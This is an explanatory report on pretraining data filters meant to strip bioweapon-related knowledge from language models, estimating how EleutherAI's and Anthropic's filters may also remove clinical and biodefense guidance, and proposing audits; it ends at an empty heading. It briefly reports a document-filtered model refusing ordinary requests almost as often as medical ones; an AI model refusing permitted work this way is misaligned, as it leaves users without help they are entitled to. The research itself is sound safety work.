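| Version | Pretraining documents | Annealing documents | Removed in pretraining | Removed in annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
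| Weak | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak | Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

Even the weak version removes pretraining documents without a second check. The pretraining data came from the web, while the annealing data also included about 31 million academic documents. The filter could therefore remove a website's copy of the tularemia guideline from the pretraining data after two matches, while the same text in a journal might stay in the annealing data. The model would then see the guideline in one stage of training instead of two.

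EleutherAI made the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small existing language model, for this one task. The training set had 198,184 labeled documents, 67,517 of them unwanted. The unwanted documents were the 15,231 forget papers, 45,801 texts in which a model had rewritten papers as articles, lectures or exams, and 6,485 web documents that Llama had labeled as unwanted. The rewritten texts were meant to help the classifier recognize the same knowledge outside scientific journals.

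The harmless examples included 53,051 web documents that the blocklist had flagged but Llama had labeled harmless. These probably gave the classifier its best chance to learn that harmless text can contain suspicious terms. However, EleutherAI's instructions to Llama favored removal. EleutherAI told Llama to label a document unwanted if any part of it met a single criterion or if the case was borderline, and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID.

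The threshold favors removal even more. The classifier scores text from 0 to 1, and EleutherAI's weak version removes anything above 0.0105. EleutherAI chose this threshold because it removed about 5 percent of the annealing data. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02 percent, so nearly 60 percent of the documents removed at the lower threshold scored below 0.5. If the scores are read as probabilities, the classifier rated most of the removed documents as more likely harmless than unwanted.

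EleutherAI says it preferred to remove too much text because it was testing whether filtering could durably keep knowledge out of a model, and missed documents would have spoiled the test. It also filled the gaps in the weak version's annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. This would help a model's general knowledge of biology, but cell biology papers wouldn't replace specific information that was removed, such as a table of tularemia drugs.

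### Why long guidelines are exposed

Many documents are too long for the classifier to process at once, so EleutherAI splits them into chunks and scores each chunk. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole document. A long document therefore has more chances to be removed by mistake than a short one.

Suppose a filter removes a document when its classifier flags any chunk, and the classifier wrongly flags each harmless chunk independently with probability p. A harmless document with n chunks then has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of being removed. With a 2 percent error rate, a 20-chunk guideline would have about a 33 percent chance of removal, while its one-chunk abstract would have a 2 percent chance.

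| Chunks in the document | 2% error rate per chunk | 10% error rate per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |

These error rates are invented, and the row that applies to a real guideline depends on the chunk size, which EleutherAI doesn't state. ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so a guideline of 15,000 words, or roughly 20,000 tokens, could fit in three chunks. It would fill 20 chunks only if each held about 1,000 tokens. With the largest possible chunks and a 2 percent error rate, the guideline's length would add only a few percentage points to the risk.

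The error rate for the subject probably matters more than the overall rate. A classifier that rarely flags harmless text in general might flag a tenth of harmless chunks about anthrax. Even a three-chunk guideline would then have a 27 percent chance of removal if the errors were independent. They are unlikely to be, because chunks of one document share a subject and vocabulary. If the classifier always flagged either all of a document's chunks or none of them, a long guideline would be no more likely to be removed than its abstract. For a given error rate, the true chance of removal should lie between the one-chunk figure and the result of the formula.

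Guidelines change subject from one part to the next, which raises the risk again. A long anthrax guideline might move from symptoms to drug doses to laboratory precautions. Most chunks could score close to zero, but a single chunk on laboratory work would be enough to remove the whole guideline, including its advice on treating children. A developer could cut only the offending passage, but EleutherAI's filter doesn't do this.

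The blocklist has a similar problem with length, which chunk size does not affect. It requires two terms whether a document has 300 words or 10,000. If terms from the list appeared at random about once in every 1,000 words of harmless medical writing, a 300-word note would contain two or more about 4 percent of the time, and a 10,000-word guideline would more than 99.9 percent of the time.

### Anthropic's six methods

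Counting matches per word would correct for length, and Anthropic has tried this. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- **Name matching.** A program searches for names on a list of sensitive terms and scores each document by their density. This was the cheapest method.
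- **Word-pair classifier.** A simple classifier called FastText learns from labeled examples which words and pairs of words are typical of harmful text.
- **Fine-tuned classifier.** A small language model learns from labeled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- **Prompted classifier.** A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, follows written rules about what to flag.
- **Holdout loss, in two forms.** One model specializes in harmful text, either through extra training or through examples in its prompt. A document is suspicious if this model predicts its words much better than an ordinary model does.

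Density matching is less likely to flag long documents that mention a disease only occasionally, such as a hospital plan for emergency beds, than short texts that repeat a name. For example, the opening summary of CDC's botulism guideline could score higher than a long article on laboratory methods that names an agent once per page. Anthropic hasn't published its list of names or said how dense they must be for a text to be flagged.

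A filter based on holdout loss could also mistake medical papers for weapons research. A model trained on harmful text about anthrax would probably get better at predicting the word "anthrax" and the technical terms that tend to follow it, many of which also appear in medical papers. Comparing this model with an ordinary one is meant to isolate what is distinctive about harmful text. The comparison works better if the difference between the models comes mostly from the text's purpose rather than its vocabulary.

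To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues needed documents they already knew were harmful or harmless. They had none, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them. For the harmless documents, the model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. For the harmful ones, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP.

The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Chen and colleagues did not calculate an F1 score for name matching because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

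Those high scores are weak evidence of how the classifier would treat medical text. The harmful documents in the test answered questions chosen for their closeness to weapons. The harmless ones answered general science questions, so few were likely to be about treating plague or vaccinating against smallpox. A classifier that flagged every mention of a threat agent could have done well on this test and still removed all five CDC guidelines.

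Chen and colleagues pretrained models on data filtered in three ways: with the fine-tuned classifier alone, with the prompted classifier as a second step, and with name matching alongside. The prompted classifier had done best in the test on synthetic documents, but adding it gave worse results than using the fine-tuned classifier alone. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a short set of written rules.

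Name matching added no consistent benefit, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the harmful documents that contained the names. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the classifier alone. This is mildly encouraging for biodefense writing, since the design does not remove a document just because it contains those names. But a classifier can still learn from its examples to react to names, and Chen and colleagues did not report a separate test on defensive medical writing.

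Cost also limited the choice of filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on an entire pretraining collection, while EleutherAI's most elaborate filter added less than 1 percent to the computation for training. A larger model might be better at telling a treatment guideline from a weapons manual, but developers have a strong reason to screen most text with small classifiers and word lists. They could still afford to send a few thousand flagged medical documents to a larger model or a physician. Neither EleutherAI nor Chen and colleagues describe such a step, or an exemption for official clinical guidance.

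Chen and colleagues highlight the results for a threshold of 0.939, compared with EleutherAI's 0.0105. The higher threshold is not necessarily more lenient, because the two classifiers learned from different examples and the same score may not mean the same thing in both. The share of documents removed would be a better comparison, but only EleutherAI reports it, for its main versions.

### What developers disclose about released models

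Both of these accounts describe experiments, but companies say much less about filtering in documents about the models they release. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's training and safety, mentions "rigorous filtering" to maintain data quality and reduce risks. The company used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool for detecting harmful content, to help keep out harmful or sensitive material. The card gives sexual content involving minors as its example.

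A later document, OpenAI's public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra, covers datasets that include scientific and technical material. It lists quality filtering, deduplication (the removal of repeated text) and "safety filtering", which could refer to weapons-related biology, abusive content or both. A reader can't tell from the term whether an anthrax treatment guideline would count as unsafe.

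The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists deduplication and classification among the cleaning and filtering methods Anthropic used throughout training. That passage doesn't specify whether "classification" means the method that Chen and colleagues chose. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Any difference in how they answer medical questions therefore comes from those safeguards, not from pretraining filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released newer models.

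In 2025, EleutherAI also examined reports on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 models. Both companies mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data but, like the other developers whose reports EleutherAI examined, gave no precise details.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full blocklist could show people which terms to avoid and might point them toward sensitive subjects. Publishing removal rates for broad kinds of text carries much less risk. A company could report what fraction of its PubMed documents a filter removed, or whether CDC guidelines stayed in the data, without revealing any blocked terms.

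Developers of models trained on genetic data can state their rules more simply. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Genomes usually come labeled with the organism's name, so developers can filter by that label. Medical articles are harder to filter this way because a label such as "anthrax" gives an article's subject but not its purpose.

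Developers may eventually use the same filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes shared filters for weapons-relevant content among its priorities for biological and chemical security. A shared filter would be easier for outside researchers to inspect, and physicians could help correct it. But if it wrongly removed a botulism guideline, that guideline would be missing from the training data of every model that used the filter, and a doctor who got a poor answer from one model could get the same answer from another.

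## What filters have been seen to remove

EleutherAI printed 12 documents that its weak filter removed from the annealing data, two chosen at random from each of six sources. None is about defending against a bioterrorist attack. The closest is an article on the deadliest viruses, which mentions smallpox.

| Source | What the two documents are about |
|---|---|
| Academic papers | Possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease; small RNA molecules in patients with hepatitis B |
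| Web pages | Immune cells and lung transplant rejection; oil prices during the pandemic |
| Wikipedia | A canceled college basketball tournament; combinations of antibiotics |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | A technical problem in sequencing single cells; protecting software from reverse engineering |
| FLAN, a collection of practice tasks for models | Translations into French, one of them on drought monitoring; the article on deadly viruses |
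| Camel, a set of science questions and answers | Protein levels in prostate cancer; making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria |

Five of the 12 documents are about infections or antibiotics, three are about other areas of biology, and four are not about biology. The basketball and oil articles mention COVID-19, which may be why the filter removed them. The reason for removing the software question is less clear. All 12 contained at least two blocklist terms and scored above the classifier's low threshold.

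### Where the removed text came from

Most of the removed annealing documents were web pages or papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature. EleutherAI expected this because the examples it used to build the filter were mostly scientific papers. The annealing data included about 31.1 million Semantic Scholar papers. The strong filter removed about 8.3 million documents from all sources, so it removed at most about 27 percent of those papers. The weak filter removed about 4.4 million documents, so it removed at most about 14 percent of them.

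The researchers also read several random documents from each source. The removed papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health or virology. The removed web pages included scientific papers that probably contained proxy knowledge, along with many false positives about COVID-19, such as nontechnical articles on its economic and social effects. The removed Wikipedia articles were similar, and most of the removed Stack Exchange documents looked like false positives. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may explain some of its mistakes on translation exercises.

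The public health papers matter most for biodefense, since public health includes guidance on stockpiles and outbreak response. But EleutherAI did not break down the removed papers by disease, so they could be about anthrax, seasonal influenza or infections caught in hospitals.

Two papers are also too few to rule out a large biodefense share. If half of the removed Semantic Scholar papers were about biodefense, a random pair would still include none of them a quarter of the time. EleutherAI calls its inspection modest and thinks its filters probably have high false positive rates. As a precaution, it has not released the removed text, so outside researchers can't simply sort it by topic.

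Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more favorable conclusion about their own filter. They read some of the flagged text and found that it matched the weapons-related information they wanted to remove, but they did not say how many samples they read or which subjects the samples covered. The two teams used different classifiers and different definitions of unwanted text, so both could be right. Neither team reported what happened to CDC's plague guideline.

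### How often the blocklist flags harmless text

EleutherAI also tested its blocklist on labeled documents. The first test set consisted mainly of WMDP's papers and rewritten versions of them. The blocklist caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents (recall), but only 58 percent of the documents it flagged were unwanted (precision). With web pages added to the test set, recall stayed at 98 percent and precision fell to 44 percent.

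Precision depends partly on how many harmless documents a test contains. To judge the risk to medical writing, it is more useful to know what fraction of the harmless documents the blocklist flagged. The published figures are enough to work this out for the test without web pages:

1. The test had 9,782 unwanted documents. With a recall of 98.02 percent, the blocklist flagged about 9,588 of them.
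2. Those made up 58.28 percent of everything the blocklist flagged, so it flagged about 16,452 documents in total.
3. The remaining 6,864 flagged documents were harmless. The test had 12,884 harmless documents, so the blocklist flagged about 53 percent of them.

By the same calculation, the blocklist flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless documents in the test with web pages, or 69 percent. This figure is misleadingly high because EleutherAI took the added pages from those the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist was bound to flag them again. False positives rose by roughly 6,640 between the two tests, close to the 6,637 harmless pages added. The 53 percent figure is the better guide to how the blocklist treats scientific text.

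Even that figure may be slightly low for biology. At least a tenth of the original harmless documents came from collections on other subjects, such as computer security, law and physics, which probably contain fewer of the listed terms. So an ordinary biology paper had a somewhat higher than even chance of being a false positive.

If the blocklist flags biodefense papers as often as it flagged the unwanted papers, the strong filter would remove about 98 percent of them. That is nearly twelve times the rate for pretraining documents as a whole, but less than twice the rate for harmless documents in the test. The blocklist may remove almost all biodefense writing, but it doesn't single it out, because it also removes much other biology writing.

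Because of WMDP's keyword exclusions, the test included few, if any, harmless papers about threat agents, a gap that particularly affects biodefense. The removal rate for such papers is probably above 53 percent, but the test can't show how far above.

EleutherAI used Llama to label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. Llama labeled 8,538 of them, or 11 percent, as unwanted, even though its instructions favored removal. If the same proportion holds for all the pretraining data, roughly 30 million of the 34.5 million documents the blocklist removed were harmless by the researchers' own definition.

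The classifier reduces this problem, though it is unclear for which kinds of text. It kept about 3.9 million annealing documents that the blocklist had flagged. According to EleutherAI, the strong and weak filters usually gave the same result for academic papers and web pages but often differed on Stack Exchange. But the annealing data contained fewer than 2.5 million Stack Exchange documents, so at least 1.4 million of the documents the classifier kept came from other sources, and some of those may have been medical papers.

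### Biodefense papers as a share of everything removed

The table shows what share of each EleutherAI filter's removals would be biodefense papers if the annealing data contained 50,000 of them and the filter removed every one.

| Filter | Annealing documents removed | Largest possible share for 50,000 biodefense papers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.3 million | 0.6% |
| Weak | 4.4 million | 1.1% |
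| Extra weak | 1.8 million | 2.8% |

The strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents from the pretraining data, and another 50,000 would be about 0.14 percent of that number. The size of the biodefense literature is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. For biodefense papers to equal even a tenth of the strong filter's removals from the annealing data, there would have to be about 834,000 of them. That would be one in every 37 Semantic Scholar documents in the annealing data, which is implausible for a specialty of this size.

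Fifty thousand biodefense papers would be about 0.16 percent of the Semantic Scholar documents. If the strong filter removed all of them, it would remove biodefense papers at least 3.7 times as often as academic papers in general, but the biodefense papers would still be a tiny part of what it removed.

EleutherAI expects higher-quality filters to remove far less data. If a future filter kept the basketball articles and most of general biology but still removed biodefense medicine, biodefense would make up a larger share of the removed text, even though the filter was more accurate overall.

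The calculation covers only medical and public health papers. Other documents that mention a threat agent, such as news stories about the anthrax letters, could add many more to the pretraining removals. But COVID-19 is much more likely to account for the largest share, given how often it turned up among the false positives and how much people have written about it.

### What other audits have counted

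In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) ran three keyword lists over CORD-19, a large collection of papers on coronaviruses and related subjects. A compact list designed for high precision removed 0.46 percent of the records, a list of hand-picked biosafety terms removed 20.87 percent, and a comprehensive list removed 70.40 percent.

The papers were the same each time, so the choice of list alone changed the removal rate by a factor of about 150. This makes it risky to generalize from EleutherAI's blocklist to others. Meng and Zhang did not run the lists on other kinds of medical papers, so their results can't show whether coronavirus research was removed at a higher rate than, say, research on heart disease.

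Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints (papers posted online before journal review) for agent names, laboratory techniques and policy terms, and 4.5 percent matched. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored 1,000 of the matches for signs of research that someone could misuse. Of these, 232 reached the threshold on at least one criterion, and the other 768 had matched a keyword but did not reach the threshold on any.

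Sharma and colleagues expected such cases and gave the word "anthrax" in historical epidemiology as an example. A second check of this kind could spare a lot of biodefense medicine from removal. The 4.5 percent also suggests that a keyword search need not flag half of biology, although searching abstracts will find fewer terms than searching full papers. When GPT-4.1 scored the same papers three times, its scores on each of the 17 criteria were too inconsistent to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions.

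Filters unrelated to biology can also remove a lot of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter for writing about AI that flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the annealing data. Its designers, like EleutherAI's, accepted low precision to get high recall. The similar totals suggest that the amount removed may reflect this choice more than the amount of dangerous text in the data.

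The most detailed audits by subject cover filters for hateful, sexual or otherwise toxic text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now rarely publish their filtering scripts or results. It also ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted how many mentions of different groups of people each filter removed. One filter, based on a list of sexual terms, removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men.

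Two of the seven filters judged quality by comparing pages with Wikipedia or with web pages Reddit users had recommended. These two removed 11 to 45 percent of the mentions, depending on the filter and the group, while the five filters for toxic text removed at most 4.2 percent. Ordinary quality filtering might therefore remove more biodefense documents than a biothreat filter does, particularly poorly formatted county guides and scanned hospital plans. EleutherAI started from a web collection that had already gone through a quality filter, so its removal figures leave out anything lost at that stage.

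In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that pretraining filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems classified differently, so the figure is not an error rate for filtered text in general.

The same study shows how much a word list and a classifier can differ on one subject. Among flagged sentences that mentioned Central Americans, the list of sexual terms matched 99.3 percent and a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1 percent. Stranisci and colleagues did not study disease names or biothreat filters. But a list that includes "plague" could be just as indiscriminate, and replacing the list with a good classifier might sharply reduce the removal rate for biodefense guidance.

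### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares biodefense guidance with similar medical writing under the same filter. A developer could do this without access to the removed training data by running its filter on a known set of medical documents and counting how many it removes. EleutherAI filtered hundreds of millions of documents in about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, so a few thousand more would take almost no extra computing time.

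The audit would need at least five groups of documents:

| Group | Why to include it |
|---|---|
| Biodefense guidance | Gives the removal rate in question |
| Virology | Shows whether the filter mainly reacts to viruses and laboratory methods |
| COVID-19 medicine | Shows the effect of pandemic vocabulary |
| General infectious disease | Shows the risk for any text about treating infections |
| Cardiology | Gives a baseline for clinical writing with little about infection |

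Auditors should match the documents they compare by length, type and year. For example, they should compare the 2025 tularemia guideline with guidelines of similar length on an ordinary infection and on heart failure. If they compared it with short cardiology abstracts instead, a higher removal rate might only reflect its length.

With 1,000 documents in each group, the margin of error for each removal rate would be about 3 percentage points. Far fewer than 1,000 official biodefense guidelines exist, and a sample of 50 would have a margin of about 14 points, so the auditors should test every guideline they can find and report journal articles separately. They should also separate papers on natural cases of a disease from papers on attacks. If a filter removes both at the same rate, it is probably triggered by mentions of the disease, but if it removes only the papers on attacks, it is probably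 triggered by mentions of terrorism.

Removal rates alone would not show which removals were mistakes. To identify those, physicians and biosecurity specialists would have to read a sample from each group without knowing what the filter had decided. They could adapt the three tiers in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), for which fifteen experts wrote 542 questions to test when models refuse to answer. The top tier is a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, the middle tier covers research with notable potential for misuse, and the lowest covers biology that a model should always discuss.

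Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the top tier from training data. The lowest tier includes harmless general information about risky subjects, and most advice on diagnosis and treatment presumably belongs there. If the readers put nearly all the removed guidelines in that tier, the developer would have good reason to restore them. However, the tiers apply to questions, and a long guideline might contain passages from more than one tier, so the readers would need a rule for mixed documents.

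The developer should publish only percentages for each group, without titles or matched terms, and should omit groups so small that a reader could work out what happened to a particular document. It should give separate figures for the blocklist, the classifier and the complete filter. For example, a blocklist might remove similar shares of biodefense guidance and virology papers, 95 and 90 percent. If the classifier then restored most of the virology papers but few of the biodefense guidelines, the complete filter would remove a much larger share of biodefense guidance.

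## What models lose when trained on filtered text

Several teams have measured knowledge loss by training matched models on either full or filtered text and asking them the same questions. None has reported how well its models answer questions about CDC's advice on the five diseases.

### Matched models with 6.9 billion parameters

EleutherAI made the comparison closest to this question, between models trained on filtered text and one trained on unfiltered text. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents twice, so they trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

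EleutherAI tested proxy knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, many of which can be answered without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and three other models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right when shown only the answer options. The team dropped those 405 and used the other 868 as a multiple-choice test. It also ran a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model sees each answer separately and the one it rates most probable counts as its choice. Guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

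| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

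The model trained with the strong filter scored no better than chance on the cloze test. On multiple choice, it lost about 42 percent of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, while the model trained with the weak filter lost half of that lead. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weak one. Differences of less than a point mean little here, because the unfiltered model scored 45.7 percent on MMLU in a separate experiment, 0.8 points above the figure in the table.

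The weakly filtered model seems to lack knowledge, not just practice with exam questions that the filter might have removed. EleutherAI tested this by training both it and the unfiltered model on 98,764 more multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on the proxy test, and the gap between them remained.

The team tested knowledge of harmless biology with MMLU's high school and college biology questions, which it counts among its tests of general capability. It found only minor effects on those tests. It left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap with WMDP. That makes sense for checking whether a filter spares unrelated biology, but a question about smallpox would be most likely to appear in the virology set.

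### Anthropic's smaller drop

At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues also trained models in pairs, replacing whatever the filter removed with documents from a larger pool. Accuracy on the proxy questions fell from 33.7 ± 0.4 to 30.8 ± 0.4 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the filtered model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Scores did not drop significantly on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions or on the tests of prose, code and general knowledge. Mathematics scores rose at some filtering thresholds and fell at others.

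This is fairly weak evidence that specialized medicine survives. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance on the proxy questions, so it may have known little specialized biology. Chen and colleagues also found that when they filtered too aggressively, the main losses were in chemistry and biology. Advice on treating plague is much closer to the unwanted text than a typical chemistry question is, so a model's answers about plague might get worse at a filtering threshold that doesn't affect its chemistry.

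### Why broad scores can hide a clinical loss

EleutherAI's main score for knowledge outside biology averages accuracy across 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects. These include anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, along with subjects such as law, history and philosophy. If accuracy fell by 10 points in each of those four medical subjects and nothing else changed, the average would fall by only about 0.75 points, assuming each subject counts equally.

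A loss confined to the five diseases would be even harder to detect. Suppose one MMLU question in 500 is about these diseases, and a filtered model's accuracy on them drops from 80 percent to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its overall score would fall by 0.11 points, far less than the difference between the unfiltered model's two MMLU scores.

A direct test would be cheap, because EleutherAI has released its models, including copies saved at the end of pretraining. It could work like this:

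1. Physicians write questions from CDC's treatment and prevention recommendations. They might ask which antibiotics to try first for plague, whether to wait for laboratory results before giving botulism antitoxin, or which smallpox vaccine suits someone with eczema.
2. They pair each question with a similar one about a disease that isn't on the lists of threat agents, such as leptospirosis, another bacterial infection that people catch from animals. The paired diseases should appear about equally often in the unfiltered training data.
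3. Researchers put the questions to the unfiltered model and to each filtered one.
4. They repeat the test with the relevant passage of guidance included in the question.

If accuracy fell by 12 points on the threat agents and 11 on the paired diseases, the filter would have damaged the model's knowledge of infectious disease medicine in general. If accuracy fell by 12 points on the threat agents but only 2 on the paired diseases, the damage would be specific to biodefense medicine. With 200 questions, each score would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the physicians would need closer to 1,000 questions to detect a modest loss.

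The questions would also have to come from material published before the training data was collected. EleutherAI's web collection was published in 2024, so it cannot include the 2025 tularemia guideline. The 2001 tularemia statement and the 2021 guidelines on plague and botulism would be fairer sources.

A bigger difficulty is that the unfiltered model may also be unable to answer the questions. It scored 52.8 percent on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72.4 percent for a Llama model of similar size. If neither model can name a drug for tularemia, their accuracy will be the same whatever the filter removed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) addressed this problem by measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. That probability can reveal a loss even when accuracy stays near chance, so the clinical test should use it too.

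### When medicine is the unwanted subject

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from training data while trying to preserve biology, a neighboring subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability.

Their definition of medicine included symptoms, diagnosis, treatment, drugs, immunology and virology, but excluded public health and epidemiology. It would so cover most of CDC's tularemia guideline, but a much smaller part of a plan for running vaccination clinics.

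In one study, researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. One series used all the text, and another used only the documents that a classifier had judged nonmedical. Two more series used token filtering, in which a classifier marks individual tokens as medical. With loss masking, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal replaces the marked tokens with a placeholder.

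The filtered models lost most of their medical knowledge, scoring at about chance level on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Performance held up in science and other subjects outside biology and medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

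Rathi and Radford also had the largest models answer common health questions in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and up to twenty times rarer by one of their figures. Document filtering reduced correct answers less.

One of the five questions picked at random for publication was how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model described food contaminated with the bacterium and its toxin. The document-filtered model listed *Salmonella*, other common food germs and a fungal toxin as causes, and its answer included advice against undercooked meat and eggs. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying and social media, and the one trained with token removal produced rambling text about cell division. Another question was how to tell a cold from COVID-19, and all three filtered models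 mentioned cold temperatures in their answers.

These are single answers from small models. Still, the document-filtered model's answer on botulism may be the most troubling for patients because it sounds like ordinary food safety advice. People are unlikely to act on a warning about social media, but someone could read the advice on undercooked meat and never suspect home-canned beans.

A biothreat filter doesn't try to remove all of medicine, so these results are closer to a worst case than a forecast. But they make it less likely that a model could learn a subject from scattered mentions. The document filter left in many web pages about other subjects that contain a little medical text, yet the model trained on them still scored near chance on the medical exams. If a biothreat filter also removed textbook chapters and news stories about botulism, a small model might learn very little about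 the disease from what remained.

The effect of filtering grew with model size in these experiments, but that trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn from a few examples that slip through. Today's leading models are much larger than 1.8 billion parameters, so the botulism answers are not a reliable guide to what they would write. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study of models trained on protein sequences, found that removing viral proteins lowered performance on those proteins, had little effect on most others, and was easy to reverse with further training. For language models, both EleutherAI and Rathi and Radford found that filtering withstands later retraining much better than safeguards added after pretraining do.

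### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford found that medical text is spread thinly across the web. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Just 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still misses much of the medical text.

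The same precision could help keep biodefense guidance in training data. If a developer wanted to exclude 400 tokens on laboratory work from a 20,000-token anthrax guideline, a perfect token filter would remove 2 percent of the guideline and leave the dosing tables.

To compare the two approaches fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For any given drop in performance on medicine, token filtering caused a smaller drop in performance on biology.

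Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, repeated the comparison with models of up to about a billion parameters and got a less flattering result. They measured damage as the increase in a model's loss on correct answers, where a higher loss means the model finds the right answer less probable. For the largest models, both filters removed about 20 percent of tokens:

| Filter | Increase in loss, medicine | Increase in loss, biology | Ratio |
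|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| Tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 3.0 |

Token filtering did more than twice as much damage to both subjects, and the ratio barely changed. The studies may disagree because Rathi and Radford measured biology with research papers in their matched comparison, while Glarou and Jaggi used exam questions. It remains uncertain whether token filtering protects a neighboring subject as well as the first study suggests.

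Labeling every token need not be laborious. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that another model can describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that also activated them. They used these labels to train a small classifier that could process a whole pretraining collection with little compute. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse, so a developer could start with the kind of labels it already has.

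Text about weapons is harder to filter than text about medicine. The words "insert the catheter" are plainly medical, but a sentence on how anthrax spores behave in the lungs could belong to a treatment guideline or to something a developer wants to remove. A token classifier that learned to mark every mention of anthrax would also mark the mentions in treatment guidelines. If the marked tokens were removed, the model might read that doctors should give ciprofloxacin without seeing the name of the disease it treats.

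Measuring what a model learns from each token could help a developer avoid this. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for tracing a model's knowledge to its training text, applies the idea to the biothreat proxy itself. It takes the model trained with EleutherAI's strong filter, trains it further on text drawn mostly from WMDP's forget collection, and estimates how much each token improved the model's answers to proxy questions. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering at random. A developer could run the same analysis on a CDC guideline to see whether its treatment tables add any proxy knowledge, because there is no safety reason to remove them if they don't.

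Token filtering may make it harder to later train a model to refuse only some requests within a subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model learned this better than the unfiltered one, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. But token-filtered models were worse at distinguishing between parts of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. A model with the same weakness in biosecurity might be hard to train to refuse questions about weapons while still answering questions about treatment.

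### Looser thresholds, replacement text and exemptions

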